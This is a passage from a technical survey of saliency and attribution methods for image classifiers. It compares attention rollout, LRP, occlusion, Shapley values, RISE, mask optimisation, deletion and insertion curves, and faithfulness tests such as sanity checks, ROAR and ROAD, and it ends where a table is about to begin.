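A patch with a large attention weight contributes much of its vector to the mixture, but that vector may lower the class's logit. Suppose one patch has a weight of 0.6 and its vector changes the car logit by −1 per unit of weight, while another has a weight of 0.2 and a vector that changes it by +4 per unit. Their direct contributions are −0.6 and +0.8. The attention map is three times as bright at the first patch, even though that patch lowers the logit. The map is also identical for "car" and "truck", because the network computes the weights before any logit.

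Raw attention weights therefore do not count as an attribution. They also cover only some of the routes from input to output, because transformer layers have skip connections, which carry each vector past the attention operation, and feed-forward blocks, which transform it further.

Attention rollout repairs part of this. As *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) describes it, the method adds the identity matrix to each layer's attention matrix to represent the skip connection, then multiplies the matrices from layer to layer:

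$$R_\ell = (A_\ell + I)\,R_{\ell-1}, \qquad R_0 = I.$$

Implementations usually also rescale each row to sum to 1. The result traces how vectors mix over the whole network, but it still has no sign and does not depend on the class. Both kinds of attention map help show how information moves between patches, but they are a poor basis for deciding which patches made an object recognisable.

### Relevance propagation

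Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the value of one logit and hands it back through the network, one layer at a time. As *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains, the shares in each layer are meant to add up to the logit, a principle called conservation. For a layer that computes weighted sums $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij}$, a common rule is

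$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon}\,R_j,$$

where $R_j$ is the relevance of output $j$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by values near zero. If an output of 4 is the sum of 6 from one input and −2 from another, and its relevance is 4, the inputs receive 6 and −2. The total is still 4, and the negative evidence stays visible.

This rule needs additions for transformers, because attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the picture, the attention weights and the patch vectors. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, supplies them. According to *HiLRP* (2026), it splits the relevance of each product equally between the two factors, replaces the softmax in attention with a linear approximation, and passes relevance unchanged through layer normalisation, a step that rescales each vector. For example, if a weight of 0.5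 multiplies a value of 4 and the product's relevance is 2, the weight and the value get 1 each. The weight's share is then passed back to the patches that determined it, so the map takes into account why the network attended to a patch.

AttnLRP needs no baseline image and takes one backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes it as the input times a gradient computed with altered rules at certain layers. It is therefore a reasonable first choice for a vision transformer when the user wants a signed map for a specific class.

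The main theoretical objection to LRP is that it can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function, as Sundararajan and colleagues show. The gradient and Integrated Gradients avoid this problem because they depend only on the function. An LRP map therefore partly reflects the network's implementation. Defenders can reply that they want to explain the network's inner workings, but then two networks that behave identically on every picture may get different "important" regions.

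Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting LRP* that AttnLRP, like earlier LRP methods, ignores the relevance of the position vectors that the network adds to the patches. If a patch contributes 3 to a sum, its position contributes 1, and the sum's relevance is 4, then 1 should go to the position. Their method keeps this share and adds it to the map.

The new method was tested on three sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer, by masking between 10% and 90% of each picture and averaging the accuracy. When the least relevant pixels are masked first, a good map should keep accuracy high. Accuracy was 55.0 with the new method and 52.2 with AttnLRP on the largest model, and 50.1 and 43.8 on the smallest. When the most relevant pixels are masked first, accuracy should fall sharply. On the largest model it fell to 9.9 with the new method and 10.8 with AttnLRP, but AttnLRP did better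 on the smallest, with 2.8 compared with 3.6.

Position relevance can mislead when the question is about an object's surface, because a patch can score highly partly due to its place in the frame, which repainting would not change. The final map of Bakish and colleagues also sums only positive relevance, so it hides negative evidence much as Grad-CAM does.

### Scores on recent models

*HiLRP* compared 14 attribution methods on 10 architectures and found that none of the earlier methods was reliable across all families of vision transformers. Attention rollout, for example, requires a class token and explicit attention matrices, which some newer designs do not have.

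The differences between methods are large on vision-language models. In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested several maps on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, using 1,000 photographs from a captioning dataset. A deletion test removes the highest-scoring pixels, and an insertion test adds them to a blank picture. The scores below give the likelihood of the model's own answer after 30% of the pixels have been removed or added, on a logarithmic scale where 0 is the blank picture and 100 is the original.

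| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 78.3 | 28.0 |
| Raw attention | 73.5 | 16.0 |
| Attention rollout | 58.5 | 38.4 |
| AttnLRP | 52.9 | 45.7 |
| Direct logit contributions | 50.3 | 45.2 |

The last row shows the researchers' own method. It multiplies each attention weight by the effect of the patch's vector on the logit, as in the example with contributions of −0.6 and +0.8, and then drops negative values. The method uses the same attention weights as raw attention, but accounting for what the vectors contain raises the insertion score from 16.0 to 45.2.

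The map also needs no backward pass. In this test it did slightly better than AttnLRP on deletion and almost as well on insertion, although *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* describes AttnLRP as more faithful than methods that use only a forward pass. The map leaves out indirect effects, in which a patch influences the output through other patches or words. Gong and colleagues accept this because they need a map fast enough to use during training.

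Even the better-known gradient maps do badly against methods that test regions directly. Gu and colleagues measured insertion over the whole range of pixels, with a maximum score of 1. For photographs that a ResNet-101 classified correctly, the plain gradient scored 0.47, while a search that revealed one region at a time and kept the most helpful scored 0.84. On a version of CLIP with a convolutional image network, the gradient and a form of Integrated Gradients both scored 0.34, while the search scored 0.67. Some of that lead arises because the search picks regions by almost the same measure that the test uses. The search also takes a lot of computation, about 4,080 forward passes per picture.

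## Finding the important regions by removing parts of the image

A more direct way to find which regions a classifier relies on is to cover parts of the image and measure how the output changes. This output can be the confidence, the logit or the margin. Most such methods need only the output, so they also work on a classifier whose weights are secret. They take more computation than a gradient map because each altered image needs its own forward pass.

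### Covering one place at a time

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus tested whether a network recognises the object itself or just its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the picture and monitored the network's output at each position. If the score for "car" drops sharply when the square covers a wheel, that suggests the network was using the wheel.

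To turn the drops into a map, a program runs the classifier once on the original picture and once on each covered version, then assigns each drop to the pixels under the square. *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) uses the relative drop. If covering a wheel lowers the confidence from 0.8 to 0.2, each pixel under the square receives $1 - 0.2/0.8 = 0.75$. The program then adds up each pixel's values over all positions of the square.

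This method runs the classifier once on the original image and once for each position of the square. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, moving the square one pixel at a time takes about 50,000 runs, and moving it 16 pixels at a time takes about 200.

The size of the square affects the map. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chose 35 as a compromise between sharp and smooth maps, a choice based on appearance. A 10-pixel square may leave enough of a wheel visible for the network to recognise it, while a 90-pixel square can cover a wheel, a door and some road at once. Selvaraju and colleagues also kept the sign of each change, so the map shows regions that may count against the class, which the ReLU in Grad-CAM removes.

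### Two headlights

Occluding one part of an image at a time can miss the importance of parts that are interchangeable. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for "car" if at least one headlight is visible and 0 otherwise, and a picture shows two headlights. Covering either one leaves the other visible, so the output stays at 1. Occlusion therefore gives both headlights a score of 0, the same as a patch of sky, even though the output depends only on them.

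Adding either headlight alone to a blank picture raises the output from 0 to 1, so each scores 1. The two scores add up to 2, twice the change in output from adding both.

Shapley values lie in between. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the gains of a cooperative game among its players, and here the players are regions of the picture. Reveal the regions one by one and credit each with the change it causes. If A comes first, A gets 1 and B gets 0. If B comes first, it is the other way round. The average over both orders is one half each. In general, if $v(S)$ is the output when only the regions in the set $S$ are visible, the Shapley value of region $i$ among $n$ regions is

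$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the regions in $S$ come before $i$. The values add up to the difference between the classifier's output for the full picture and its output for the blank one.

This tidy division hides something. Take a second classifier that outputs 1 only if both headlights are visible:

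| Score of each headlight | One headlight is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Drop when it is removed | 0 | 1 |
| Gain when it is added to a blank picture | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The Shapley values are identical for two classifiers that work in opposite ways, while the other two scores tell them apart.

Which score to use depends on the question. The removal score predicts whether the classifier will still recognise the car when something hides one headlight. The addition score shows whether one headlight alone is enough, which matters to someone deciding what to paint on a blank surface. Shapley values are useful for comparing contributions, such as whether lights or wheels add more to the classifier's confidence over many pictures. They also divide credit among interchangeable parts, so if any one of ten parts is enough, each gets only 0.1.

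Exact Shapley values require the classifier's output for every subset of the $n$ regions, which takes $2^n$ evaluations. For 50 regions that is about $10^{15}$, so practical programs average over a sample of random orderings of the regions. A hundred orderings of 50 regions take about 4,900 evaluations.

### Random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, also hide many combinations of regions, but with a simpler calculation. For each mask, a program draws a coarse grid of, say, 7 by 7 cells and makes each cell visible with probability $p$. It enlarges the grid to a little more than the size of the picture, with soft transitions between cells, and crops it at a random offset. After multiplying the picture by the mask, it records the confidence. With $N$ masks $M_k$, the score of pixel $\lambda$ is

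$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_k)\,M_k(\lambda),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Apart from the soft transitions, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows, this is just the average output over the masks that leave the pixel visible.

The cells are coarse because switching single pixels on and off can change a network's output erratically, and because there are far too many pixel-level masks to sample well.

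For the classifier that needs one headlight, with $p = 0.5$, each headlight scores 1, because the output is always 1 when that headlight is visible. The sky scores 0.75, because at least one headlight is visible in three quarters of the masks. So a RISE score of 0.75 can mean that a region contributes nothing. Only differences within a map are informative, and in a real picture with many useful parts they can be much smaller than 0.25. The method therefore needs many masks, and recent comparisons use 5,000.

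RISE maps can help to explain errors. In one example, a ResNet-50 detected both sheep and a cow in a photograph of several sheep. The map for "sheep" highlighted the white sheep, and the map for "cow" highlighted the black one. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data had few black sheep. The maps are consistent with that, but they show only which animal supported "cow", not whether its colour was the reason.

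### Masks found by optimisation

Instead of averaging over many masks, one can look for a single good one. Fong and Vedaldi's *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) treats the mask as an unknown and adjusts it by gradient steps, which requires access to the network. The mask $m$ has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 blurs it. The search maximises

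$$\Phi(m \otimes x) - \lambda\|m\|_1 - \beta\,\mathcal{S}(m),$$

where $\Phi(m \otimes x)$ is the output for the masked picture, the second term penalises large masks and the third penalises irregular ones. Without such restrictions, the search tends to find odd patterns that exploit quirks of the network.

The difficulty is that the mask depends on how $\lambda$ and $\beta$ balance the output against the mask's area and shape. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, instead fix the area and search for the best smooth mask of that size. To enforce the area, they sort the mask's values and penalise any difference from a list with the right number of zeros and ones. They do this for six areas, from 5% to 80% of the image, and report the smallest one that brings the logit up to its original level. With 1,600 gradient steps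 per area, one image requires 9,600 forward and backward passes.

In a photograph of a porcupine, keeping only the best 15% or so of the picture gave a higher score than keeping all of it. Blurring the best 20% or so lowered the score about as much as blurring the whole picture.

These two searches can identify different regions as important. For the classifier that needs only one headlight, the smallest mask that preserves the output contains either A or B, chosen arbitrarily, while the smallest mask that destroys the output contains both. A region that a preservation mask leaves out may therefore be as useful to the classifier as the one it keeps.

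Because each mask size is searched for separately, a region in the 5% mask may be missing from the 10% mask. *Saliency as a Schedule* (Singh and Namboodiri) avoids this by optimising a ranking of the pixels. The method cuts the ranking at 20 levels, so that each mask contains all the smaller ones, and improves the network's output for all 20 masks at once. Each ImageNet picture takes 800 gradient steps, so the network processes 16,000 masked copies of it.

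### What to put in the gap

A network needs a value for every pixel, so a region can only be removed by replacing it with something else. The replacement can itself be evidence for a class. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background, which a classifier may take for a balloon. Similarly, a black disc over a pale wheel might look like a tyre.

Black and the average colour are the simplest fills. They erase all detail but create sharp edges, and a black fill, like a black baseline, misses black tyres because it barely changes them. Blur avoids the edges but leaves coarse shapes and colours behind. Petsiuk and colleagues observe that a good classifier can often use the surroundings to compensate for a small blurred patch. They therefore prefer to remove regions by filling them with a constant colour, and to add regions to a blurred copy of the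 image.

Another option is to fill the gap with something plausible from an image-generating model, such as more road in place of a car. The result looks like an ordinary photograph, but the generator may put a new wheel where the old one was, and the map then depends on the generator as well as the classifier. When testing their maps, Singh and Namboodiri instead fill the gap by interpolating from nearby pixels and adding noise, which takes less computation.

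Vision transformers can avoid this problem because they can process a shorter sequence of patches. TIS, one of the methods that Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) compare in *Learn to Rank*, leaves patches out. A network trained only on complete images may still respond oddly to the missing patches.

To explain why a repainted object is more recognisable, it is usually best to fill the removed region with the old surface, which can also serve as the baseline for Integrated Gradients. If we put the plain grey door back on the repainted car, the drop in the margin measures the effect of the door's new paint rather than the effect of having a door.

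### Deletion and insertion curves

The same idea serves to compare maps. The deletion and insertion tests mentioned earlier, which Petsiuk and colleagues proposed, need only a ranking of the pixels or regions. They remove these from the picture, or add them to a blank or blurred one, highest first. Plotting the confidence after each step gives a curve, and its average height is the score:

$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f(\text{top } k \text{ removed}), \qquad \text{insertion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f(\text{only top } k \text{ visible}).$$

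A good ranking should make the confidence fall quickly under deletion and rise quickly under insertion, so a low deletion score and a high insertion score are best.

Suppose a picture has four regions, and one map ranks them wheels, windows, road, sky. A second map ranks them in reverse. The confidence in "car" might develop like this:

| Ranking and test | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Score |
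|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels first, deletion | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.20 |
| Wheels first, insertion | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Sky first, deletion | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.525 |
| Sky first, insertion | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.425 |

The map that ranks the wheels first scores best on both tests. The scores depend only on the order of the regions, so a map that gives the wheels 0.9 and the windows 0.1 scores the same as one that gives them 0.51 and 0.49.

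These tests don't penalise a map for highlighting the road if the network uses the road to recognise cars, whereas a comparison with hand-drawn boxes around the cars would. However, their scores depend on the fill. On ViT-B/16, Schinagl and colleagues found that the same Integrated Gradients maps had an insertion score of 0.51 with black fill and 0.61 with blur. Scores from papers that use different fills are therefore not comparable, and there is evidence that the curves can mislead in other ways.

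### Searching for the best order

If the goal is a good ranking, a program can search for one directly. Greedy search, which outscored the gradient maps earlier, tries revealing each hidden region at every step and keeps the one that helps most. Ranking 64 regions takes $64 + 63 + \dots + 1 = 2{,}080$ trials. In each trial, recent versions measure both the confidence when only the chosen regions are visible and the drop in confidence when only those regions are hidden. This doubles the number of evaluations to 4,160.

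The headlights show why the second measurement is useful. Once headlight A is visible, adding headlight B does not raise the confidence. But hiding both makes the classification fail, while hiding A alone does not, so B still gets a point and ranks above the sky.

*PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces computation by not rescoring every region at every step. Each phase begins with one pass over the remaining regions, which accepts the best region, discards those with a negligible gain and postpones the middling ones. The method then re-evaluates only the promising regions, from a window of up to 16, before accepting them. Under certain assumptions, the computation grows in proportion to the number of regions instead of its square. The main assumption is that the regions fall into groups, such as the pieces of one wheel, and that most of the gain comes from the first region in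 each group.

The experiments used three classifiers, each tested on 5,000 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. Each photograph was divided into about 50 regions. The results here are for CLIP ViT-L/14, a version of CLIP that uses a vision transformer. HSIC also uses random masks, but it measures the statistical dependence between the masks and the classifier's output.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Evaluations per picture |
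|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.440 | 0.478 | not reported |
| RISE | 0.636 | 0.316 | 5,000 |
| HSIC | 0.676 | 0.262 | 1,536 |
| Greedy search | 0.824 | 0.139 | 1,736 |
| PhaseWin | 0.799 | 0.163 | 872 |

PhaseWin halves the computation and scores only slightly lower on this network and on ResNet-101, where the insertion score falls from 0.793 to 0.767. On the convolutional version of CLIP, it falls further, from 0.653 to 0.598.

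Another test is closer to the problem of a missed car, because it uses photographs that the classifier got wrong. For each classifier, the researchers took 2,000 such photographs and ranked the regions by their support for the true class. They then added the regions in that order and recorded the highest confidence in the true class at any step. On CLIP ViT-L/14, this peak averaged 0.74 with greedy search, 0.70 with PhaseWin and 0.45 with RISE. So in many of these photographs, the classifier could find the right class once the search had hidden the misleading parts. Some of these successes may be luck, though, because a search that tries many hundreds of combinations can find one where the outline of the hidden regions happens to raise the confidence.

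Greedy search tests one region at a time, so it can miss regions that help only in combination. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu and colleagues choose the first few regions together. Their method, TRACE, samples 32 masks that each show 8 of 64 regions, keeps the 7 best, and makes the regions in them more likely to appear in the next round. After five rounds and 160 masks, the regions in the best mask come first in the order, and greedy search orders the rest.

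On ResNet-101, TRACE raised the insertion score from 0.841 to 0.848 and reduced the number of evaluations from about 4,080 to 3,730, but the deletion score worsened from 0.130 to 0.142. On the convolutional CLIP network, a related method that starts from pairs of larger regions raised the insertion score from 0.668 to 0.704, but the deletion score worsened from 0.046 to 0.075. Both methods choose their starting regions by measuring the classifier's confidence when only those regions are visible, which favours the insertion score.

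The choice of regions is also less stable than a finished map makes it appear. Across 100 photographs, the four top-ranked regions of an eight-region mask shared only 43% of their members with the mask TRACE found when set to choose four. Random sampling probably explains some of this mismatch, and interchangeable regions probably explain some of the rest. Either way, it would be wrong to call any one set "the four regions that the classifier uses".

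### Learning to predict the order

Schinagl and colleagues train a network, the explainer, to output a complete map in one pass instead of running a separate search for each picture. During training, a program averages the explainer's map over a grid, hides and reveals the cells in order of their average values, and runs the classifier on the results. Training adjusts the explainer to lower the deletion score and raise the insertion score. Ordinary sorting gives no useful gradient, because a small change in the map either leaves the order unchanged or makes it jump. The researchers therefore use a soft version of sorting, in which a cell can be, for example, 70% in first place and 30% in second.

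Each classifier needs its own explainer. For ViT-B/16, training took about 4.5 hours on four graphics processors. The trained explainer then produces a map in 0.016 seconds, compared with 1.17 seconds for TIS and 13.6 seconds for MDA, which optimises the order of patches separately for each picture. Including training, the explainer takes less total time than TIS after about 14,000 maps and less than MDA after about 1,200.

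On the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, averaged over black, mean-coloured and blurred fill, the explainer scored 0.138 on deletion and 0.611 on insertion, while TIS scored 0.142 and 0.638. Three extra gradient steps on each image improved the explainer's scores to 0.122 and 0.649 and took about half a second per image in total. The fill again affects the ranking of methods. Without the extra steps, MDA has the higher insertion score with black fill and the explainer has it with blur. On ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, Grad-CAM had a better insertion score than the explainer even after the explainer's extra steps (0.627 against 0.608), but a much worse deletion score (0.275 against 0.158).

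An explainer that predicts a map instead of measuring it can miss changes made to the classifier after the explainer was trained. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on photographs in which every pair of sunglasses came with a small white circle, until it classified all sunglasses with the circle correctly. The explainer, trained on the original network, still highlighted the usual features of sunglasses. The map moved towards the circle only with the extra gradient steps, which used the altered network.

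A method that optimises a score will tend to do well on that score. Schinagl and colleagues also tried two measures that their explainer had not trained on, using 5,000 photographs that ViT-B/16 classified with high confidence. MAS takes into account the size of the attributions as well as their order. ROAD compares removing the least relevant regions first with removing the most relevant first, and uses the noisy interpolated fill. Higher is better in every column:

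| Method | Insertion minus deletion | MAS | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIS | 0.565 | 0.230 | 0.543 |
| MDA | 0.624 | 0.497 | 0.498 |
| Learned explainer | 0.716 | 0.471 | 0.555 |

MDA and the explainer both optimise insertion and deletion, and both clearly beat TIS on that measure and on the closely related MAS. On ROAD, MDA does worse than TIS, and the explainer's lead over TIS shrinks from 0.151 to 0.012.

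## Checking whether a saliency map reflects the classifier

A saliency map can look convincing and still miss what the classifier uses, as the learned explainer missed the white circle in the sunglasses experiment. Such a map lacks faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the classifier uses. Some checks of faithfulness take far more work than others, so it makes sense to start with one that requires no training and can rule out a method altogether.

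### Randomising the weights

A network with random weights cannot recognise anything, so if a method produces the same map for the trained network and a randomised copy, the map cannot explain what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of Inception-v3 with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and compared the map with the original after each step.

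The input gradient and Grad-CAM changed when the network's weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation, a version of the input gradient that sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back, hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which takes its fine detail from guided backpropagation, also hardly changed. Both maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. The stripes and pointed ears that Guided Grad-CAM shows on a cat may therefore just be edges in the photograph.

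Integrated Gradients passed or failed depending on how the researchers compared the maps. Suppose four pixels have attributions of 4, −3, 2 and −1 before randomisation and −4, 3, −2 and 1 afterwards. The two maps are identical if the comparison ignores signs, but opposite if it keeps them. For Integrated Gradients on Inception-v3, the signed rank correlation (agreement in how two maps order the pixels) fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but a bird was still visible in the map. Integrated Gradients multiplies each gradient by the picture minus the baseline, so the picture's structure appears in the map.

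Later work found faults in the test itself. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined SSIM, one of the similarity measures that Adebayo and colleagues had used. For two patches $A$ and $B$ it contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If both maps are pure noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the factor. A method that draws random numbers would therefore get nearly the best possible score. Gradients of deep networks are noisy, which may account for part of their good result.

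Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should not change completely when the later layers are randomised. If the early layers don't respond to a stretch of plain sky, no later layer can recover it, so the sky should stay dark on the map whatever the later weights are. They point out that guided backpropagation and LRP do badly on the randomisation test but clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients on a test that blurs the highlighted regions and measures the drop in the output.

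The result also depends on the pictures used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with two objects and trained networks to label them by one object or the other. Guided backpropagation passed this test, as the plain gradient did, because its maps highlighted the object that determined the label. This is some evidence that it can tell objects apart, but it doesn't show that the fine detail within an object reflects the classifier.

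Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two repairs. One averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the picture before comparing, and randomises the layers nearest the pixels first. The other abandons the comparison of maps and measures how much the entropy $\xi$ of the attribution values rises after full randomisation:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\text{map of random network}) - \xi(\text{original map})}{\xi(\text{original map})}.$$

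A rise in the map's complexity from 2.0 to 2.5 gives a score of 0.25. This score avoids rewarding noise, but a map that moved from the car to the sky without becoming more complex would score 0. None of the ten attribution methods tested was consistently best across four combinations of network and dataset.

Researchers still use modified versions of the original test. *Playing the network backward* (2026) runs it on 565 photographs and deliberately leaves out SSIM. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues applied it to their brain-scan classifier, using 60 scans and five random draws. The middle column gives the rank correlation between the original map and the map produced after randomising only the final classification layers.

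| Method | Correlation with original map | Peak on the tumour |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.27 | 25.4% |
| SVD-Fusion CAM | 0.28 | 43.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.33 | 19.9% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.68 | 23.6% |
| LayerCAM | 0.92 | 30.7% |
| Eigen-CAM | 1.00 | 12.2% |

Eigen-CAM uses only the activations of a convolutional layer, so changing later layers cannot affect its map. Attention rollout would give the same result for a similar reason. LayerCAM's result is more surprising because the method weights each cell of a layer by its own positive gradient. It located tumours better than any other method in the table except SVD-Fusion CAM, but its map barely changed when the network could no longer classify them.

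When more layers were random, most of the remaining methods had similar correlations, with differences smaller than the variation between random draws. The test is therefore good at detecting maps that ignore the classifier but poor at ranking the others. Passing it is necessary but, as Sarpong and Commey note, not sufficient to show that a map reflects the classifier.

### Removing pixels and retraining

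A map that passes may still highlight the wrong pixels. Deletion and insertion curves test this, but they use pictures unlike any the classifier was trained on. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how serious this problem is by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet picture with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a new ResNet-50 trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed for the task was therefore still there, and the original network had failed mainly because the damaged pictures were unlike its training data.

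Their benchmark, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), therefore retrains the classifier after every removal. It computes a map for each training and test picture and replaces the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels. For each percentage, it trains five networks from scratch and averages their accuracy, with lower accuracy indicating a better map.

The researchers tested the effect of retraining on an artificial dataset with 16 inputs, only 4 of which carry information. They used the worst possible ranking, which removes the 12 uninformative inputs first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which would wrongly suggest that the ranking was good. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until they began removing the informative inputs.

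On all three photograph datasets, and at every level of removal, removing the pixels chosen by the best-known maps (the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients) did less damage than removing random pixels. SmoothGrad didn't help. Two variants of it did far better than random. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

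The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a different network from the one the map explains. Suppose a classifier recognises cars by their wheels and a map correctly highlights them. After the wheels are removed from the images, a new network can learn to use doors and windows, so accuracy stays high and the map scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature has been removed. ROAR measures how much information about the class is found only in the highlighted pixels, which may not be the information the original classifier used.

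Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found a more damaging problem in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They blurred the finished maps and ran ROAR again. Blurring uses neither the network nor the picture, so it cannot add information about the classifier, yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons, probably because ROAR then removes connected patches. On photographs of 200 bird species, removing a random half of the pixels left a retrained network with 71% accuracy, while removing one random rectangle of the same area left it with 28%. A network can fill in scattered pixels from their neighbours, but it cannot recover a whole bird that way. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two winning methods tended to remove whole objects, so part of that success may come from the shape of the removed area.

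ROAD (Remove and Debias) avoids retraining by using the noisy interpolated fill, which makes the removed area much harder to see. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), which introduced ROAD, reports that this fill gives nearly the same ranking of methods with and without retraining, with a rank correlation of 0.84 when the most relevant pixels are removed first and 0.94 when the least relevant are. That makes ROAD the more practical choice, but it has the same weakness for blur. Song and colleagues found that blurring improved ROAD scores in 78 of 81 comparisons.

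A simple control is to compare a map's removal score with the scores of a blurred copy of the map and of random patches of similar size. If the blurred copy scores better, the removal score partly measures smoothness.

### How the evaluation affects the ranking

ROAR and ROAD were designed for convolutional networks, but the problem of fill persists in current transformers. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested seven kinds of saliency map on a breast MRI classifier built on DINOv3, a recent vision transformer. The classifier labels scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. The researchers ran the deletion test on 116 scans, using four ways of removing a patch. Three replace the patch's pixels with a fixed value. The fourth, attention masking, excludes the patch from the network's attention computation, so it needs no fill.

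The table gives deletion scores, where lower is better. Gradient attention rollout is a version of attention rollout that uses gradients to make the map specific to a class.

| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
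| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

With black fill, HiResCAM looks slightly worse than chance and the best method is barely better than chance. With attention masking, all three methods are clearly better than chance. The "black" was ten standard deviations below the average brightness, darker than anything in the test scans. A few such patches probably disrupt the classifier's output wherever they are, so the order in which patches are filled hardly matters. Poolpol and colleagues make this criticism of fixed fills in general, but their results support it mostly for black, because filling with the darkest value in the scan separates good maps from random ones almost as well as attention masking does.

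Evaluators also choose whether to compare maps that explain a particular class with maps that don't. With attention masking, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and ordinary attention rollout scored 0.413, where lower is better. When the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its score worsened to 0.475. They conclude that part of its lead came from having access to the class and not from tracing evidence better. The averaged version also used absolute gradients in place of the ReLU, so the comparison changes two things at once. Access to the class is still an advantage for someone who wants to know why a car was classified as a car.

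The study is small and its classifier was right only 57% of the time, so Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout, which had similar results, are best treated as tied. The effect of black fill is much larger than the uncertainty in these results.

Some scores fail to distinguish between methods. *Does Explainability Transfer?* tested 13 methods on eight networks, using 1,000 pictures. One of its measures, faithfulness correlation, alters small random sets of input values and checks whether the output changes most when their attributions are high. Every average score lay between −0.07 and 0.09, while the scores for individual pictures had a standard deviation of more than 0.2. A statistical test found no significant difference between the methods (p = 0.57). At the settings used, which included 20 random sets per picture, the measure produces mostly noise.

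### Stability under tiny changes

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed that saliency maps often differ even when two pictures look the same and the classifier gives them the same output. They searched for changes too small for people to notice that kept the predicted class but moved the attribution to other parts of the picture. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame*, went further and made the map match a target of their choice while the output stayed almost constant.

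They traced the problem to curvature, which a function of one input can illustrate:

$$f(x) = x + 0.01\,\sin(1000x).$$

The second term never changes the output by more than 0.01. But the slope is $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, which is 11 at $x = 0$ and −9 at $x \approx 0.003$. Moving between these points reverses the sign of the gradient while raising the output by only 0.003. In a picture, an attacker can search about 150,000 directions for similar reversals. Dombrowski and colleagues made maps harder to manipulate by replacing each ReLU with a smoother function when computing the explanation.

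The gradient in this example is correct at both points, but its instability shows that the slope at one point is a poor summary of how the function behaves nearby. An explanation of why a car is recognisable should still hold after a change in a few pixel values that nobody can see.

Current networks differ greatly here. *Does Explainability Transfer?* made three slightly altered copies of each picture and recorded the largest change in the map. Lower values mean greater stability:

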